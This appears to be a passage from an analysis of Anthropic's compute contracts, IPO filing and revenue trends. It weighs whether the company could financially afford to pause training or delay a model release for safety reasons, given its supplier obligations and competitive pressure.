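A fixed contract makes waiting more expensive because Anthropic can no longer save money by using less. The increase depends on whether Anthropic has another use for the chips. In late 2026 it probably would have, because it was short of capacity. The increase would be larger if Anthropic had ordered more chips than it needed.

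Pausing the training of new models would free even more capacity. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending went on serving customers. Anthropic could use some of the remaining compute to serve paying customers, and a short pause might increase its profit for a while.

The greater danger is that customers, many of whom can leave at short notice, would switch to a better model. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second but only 47% from the second to the third, and Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when Claude was weaker compared with its rivals. A company without compute contracts could lose customers too, but Anthropic would still owe its suppliers while its sales fell.

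Anthropic could afford to wait for now. Its savings of roughly $250 billion would cover its contractual commitments for about two and a half years without revenue, leaving aside salaries and other costs, so a delay of a few months would use only a small part of them. A delay could also make Anthropic miss the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, but only $10 billion of that funding remains. The pressure will grow later in the decade as the annual bills rise, and more so if Anthropic spends its savings.

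Mowshowitz is sceptical that Anthropic would make large sacrifices for safety on its own. He reads the S-1 as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices to reduce it. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. Competition explains this position at least as well as the compute bills do, because Anthropic would lose fewer customers if every developer slowed down than if it did so alone, while its bills would be the same in both cases.

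If Anthropic delayed a model release, the cloud providers could not use their shares to punish it. Delaware law also protects the directors of a public benefit corporation who make an informed, disinterested and reasonable decision to put its public purpose ahead of some profit. As suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have little reason to object, because Anthropic owes them the minimum payments whether or not it releases the model. They would lose marketplace fees, and their Anthropic shares might lose value. But Amazon and Google also sell competing models, and a delay to Claude would help them win customers.
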